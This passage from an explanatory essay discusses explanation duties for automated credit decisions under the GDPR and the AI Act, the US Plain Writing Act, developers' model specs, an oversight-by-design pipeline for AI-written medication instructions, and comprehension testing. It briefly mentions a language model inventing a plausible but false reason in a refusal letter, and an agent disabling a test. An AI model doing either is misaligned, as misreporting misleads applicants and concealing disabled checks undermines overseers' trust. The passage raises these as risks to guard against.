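But the two texts may disagree, as CK's score and her refusal did. The bank can reduce this risk by producing both from the same record of points. If a language model writes the letter, it needs that record too. Otherwise it may supply a plausible reason, such as low income.

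The reviewer's role also affects which law applies. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover decisions "based solely on automated processing". They probably apply if the reviewer just follows the score, since the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. If the reviewer makes up her own mind, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead.

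Lawyers and consumer groups are still debating how much Article 86 adds. The blog post *Right to explanation* argues that Article 86 has limited scope because the GDPR already requires an explanation of individual decisions. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively. On BEUC's reading, Article 86 could extend much of CK's protection to decisions in which a person takes part.

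### The US Plain Writing Act

The United States has a plain-language law, the Plain Writing Act of 2010, but it applies to federal agencies. It requires them to write clearly in documents that people need to get a benefit or service, file their taxes or comply with a federal requirement. It defines plain writing as clear, concise, well organised and suited to its subject and intended audience. The Act does not cover regulations.

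The Plain Writing Act would require an agency's letter about a benefit to be plain even if a language model drafted it. The Act doesn't cover a private bank's letters, though the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. The Plain Writing Act also makes agencies train their staff and report on their progress, but it gives readers no right to sue over a confusing document. CK, by contrast, could take her case to a data-protection authority and the courts.

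### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including their honesty and style. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI said its style guidance aimed for "clarity and usability". The September 2025 version added rules for agents, which should stay within a scope agreed with the user and report side effects. Under those rules, an agent that disables a test should tell the user.

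Anthropic's constitution for Claude is more direct about human review. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to keep its work legible to people when it helps develop AI, and warns that because Claude works so fast, it may need to take active steps to make its work possible to oversee. Anthropic also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and to give reasoning that reflects what really led to its answer.

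Google's closest counterpart may be its policy guidelines for the Gemini app, which mostly cover harmful content to avoid, not how clearly the app should write.

These documents state aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, by OpenAI researchers (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), calls the Spec a "north star" and introduces tests of how well models follow it. Such tests can find a model that ignores its instructions on style, but they would need to include human readers to show that the people who need its explanations understand them.

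The available measurements show a gap between developers' aims and their models' behaviour. Claude Opus 5 came out after the constitution, yet it was among the models whose dense style Clark and colleagues documented. Opus 5.5 did better, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the constitution contributed. Google reports on the legibility of its models' reasoning but has no comparable public rule.

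### Building review into the interface

A developer could also build the requirement into the software. In February 2026, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, proposed a system that checks AI-written text before anyone relies on it, and sends doubtful text to a person. Their example is a set of medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities or low vision:

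1. A language model writes the instructions from clinical text, following templates and rules for the patient's needs.
2. Programs score the result for readability, similarity in meaning to the source, and factual consistency.
3. If a score misses its threshold, the instructions contradict the patient's medication data, or a safety warning is missing, a person must review the text before release.
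4. Reviewers approve, correct or reject the text and record why. Readers can also rate how easy it is to understand, from 1 to 5.
5. Supervisors watch how often the system asks for review, and adjust its rules and thresholds.

The separate checks matter because the system's readability formulas, like Flesch-Kincaid, can't detect a false statement. If the model, working in Spanish, told a patient to take a pill every "doce" (twelve) hours instead of every "ocho" (eight), the readability scores would stay the same, but the patient would take two pills a day instead of three. The comparison with the medication data should catch this error.

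Jerry and colleagues accept that automated scores are a poor substitute for comprehension, so they use them only to decide what needs review. This is sensible, but a misleading text with good scores could reach the patient without anyone reviewing it first. They give no threshold values and haven't yet tested the system with users. The 1-to-5 ratings won't fully make up for that, because the medical trials found little connection between how clear people thought a text was and how much they understood. Asking "When should you take the next pill?" would be a better check of understanding.

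### Could a law test comprehension?

Regulators could set a standard based on such questions. Words like "clear", "comprehensible" and "meaningful" leave companies, authorities and courts to decide how much understanding is enough. The Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, and technical standards are forthcoming. Either could include a test with readers. The plain-language standard ISO 24495-1 already recommends testing texts on readers, but it sets no pass mark.

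The EU has long had a pass mark for medicines. A Commission guideline from 2009 covers the leaflets inside medicine packets. When manufacturers test a leaflet, 90% of participants should be able to find the information that each question asks for, and 90% of those should show that they understand it:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

So about four in five participants must both find and understand each point. A bank could test its refusal letters the same way, by asking people which data the bank used, what would have changed the result and how to challenge it. It could also give reviewers sample cases with known errors and count how many they override.

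A comprehension test scored against what Dun & Bradstreet sent CK wouldn't have protected her. The correct answers would have to come from the bank's record of the decision, and someone other than the person who wrote the letter would have to check that record.
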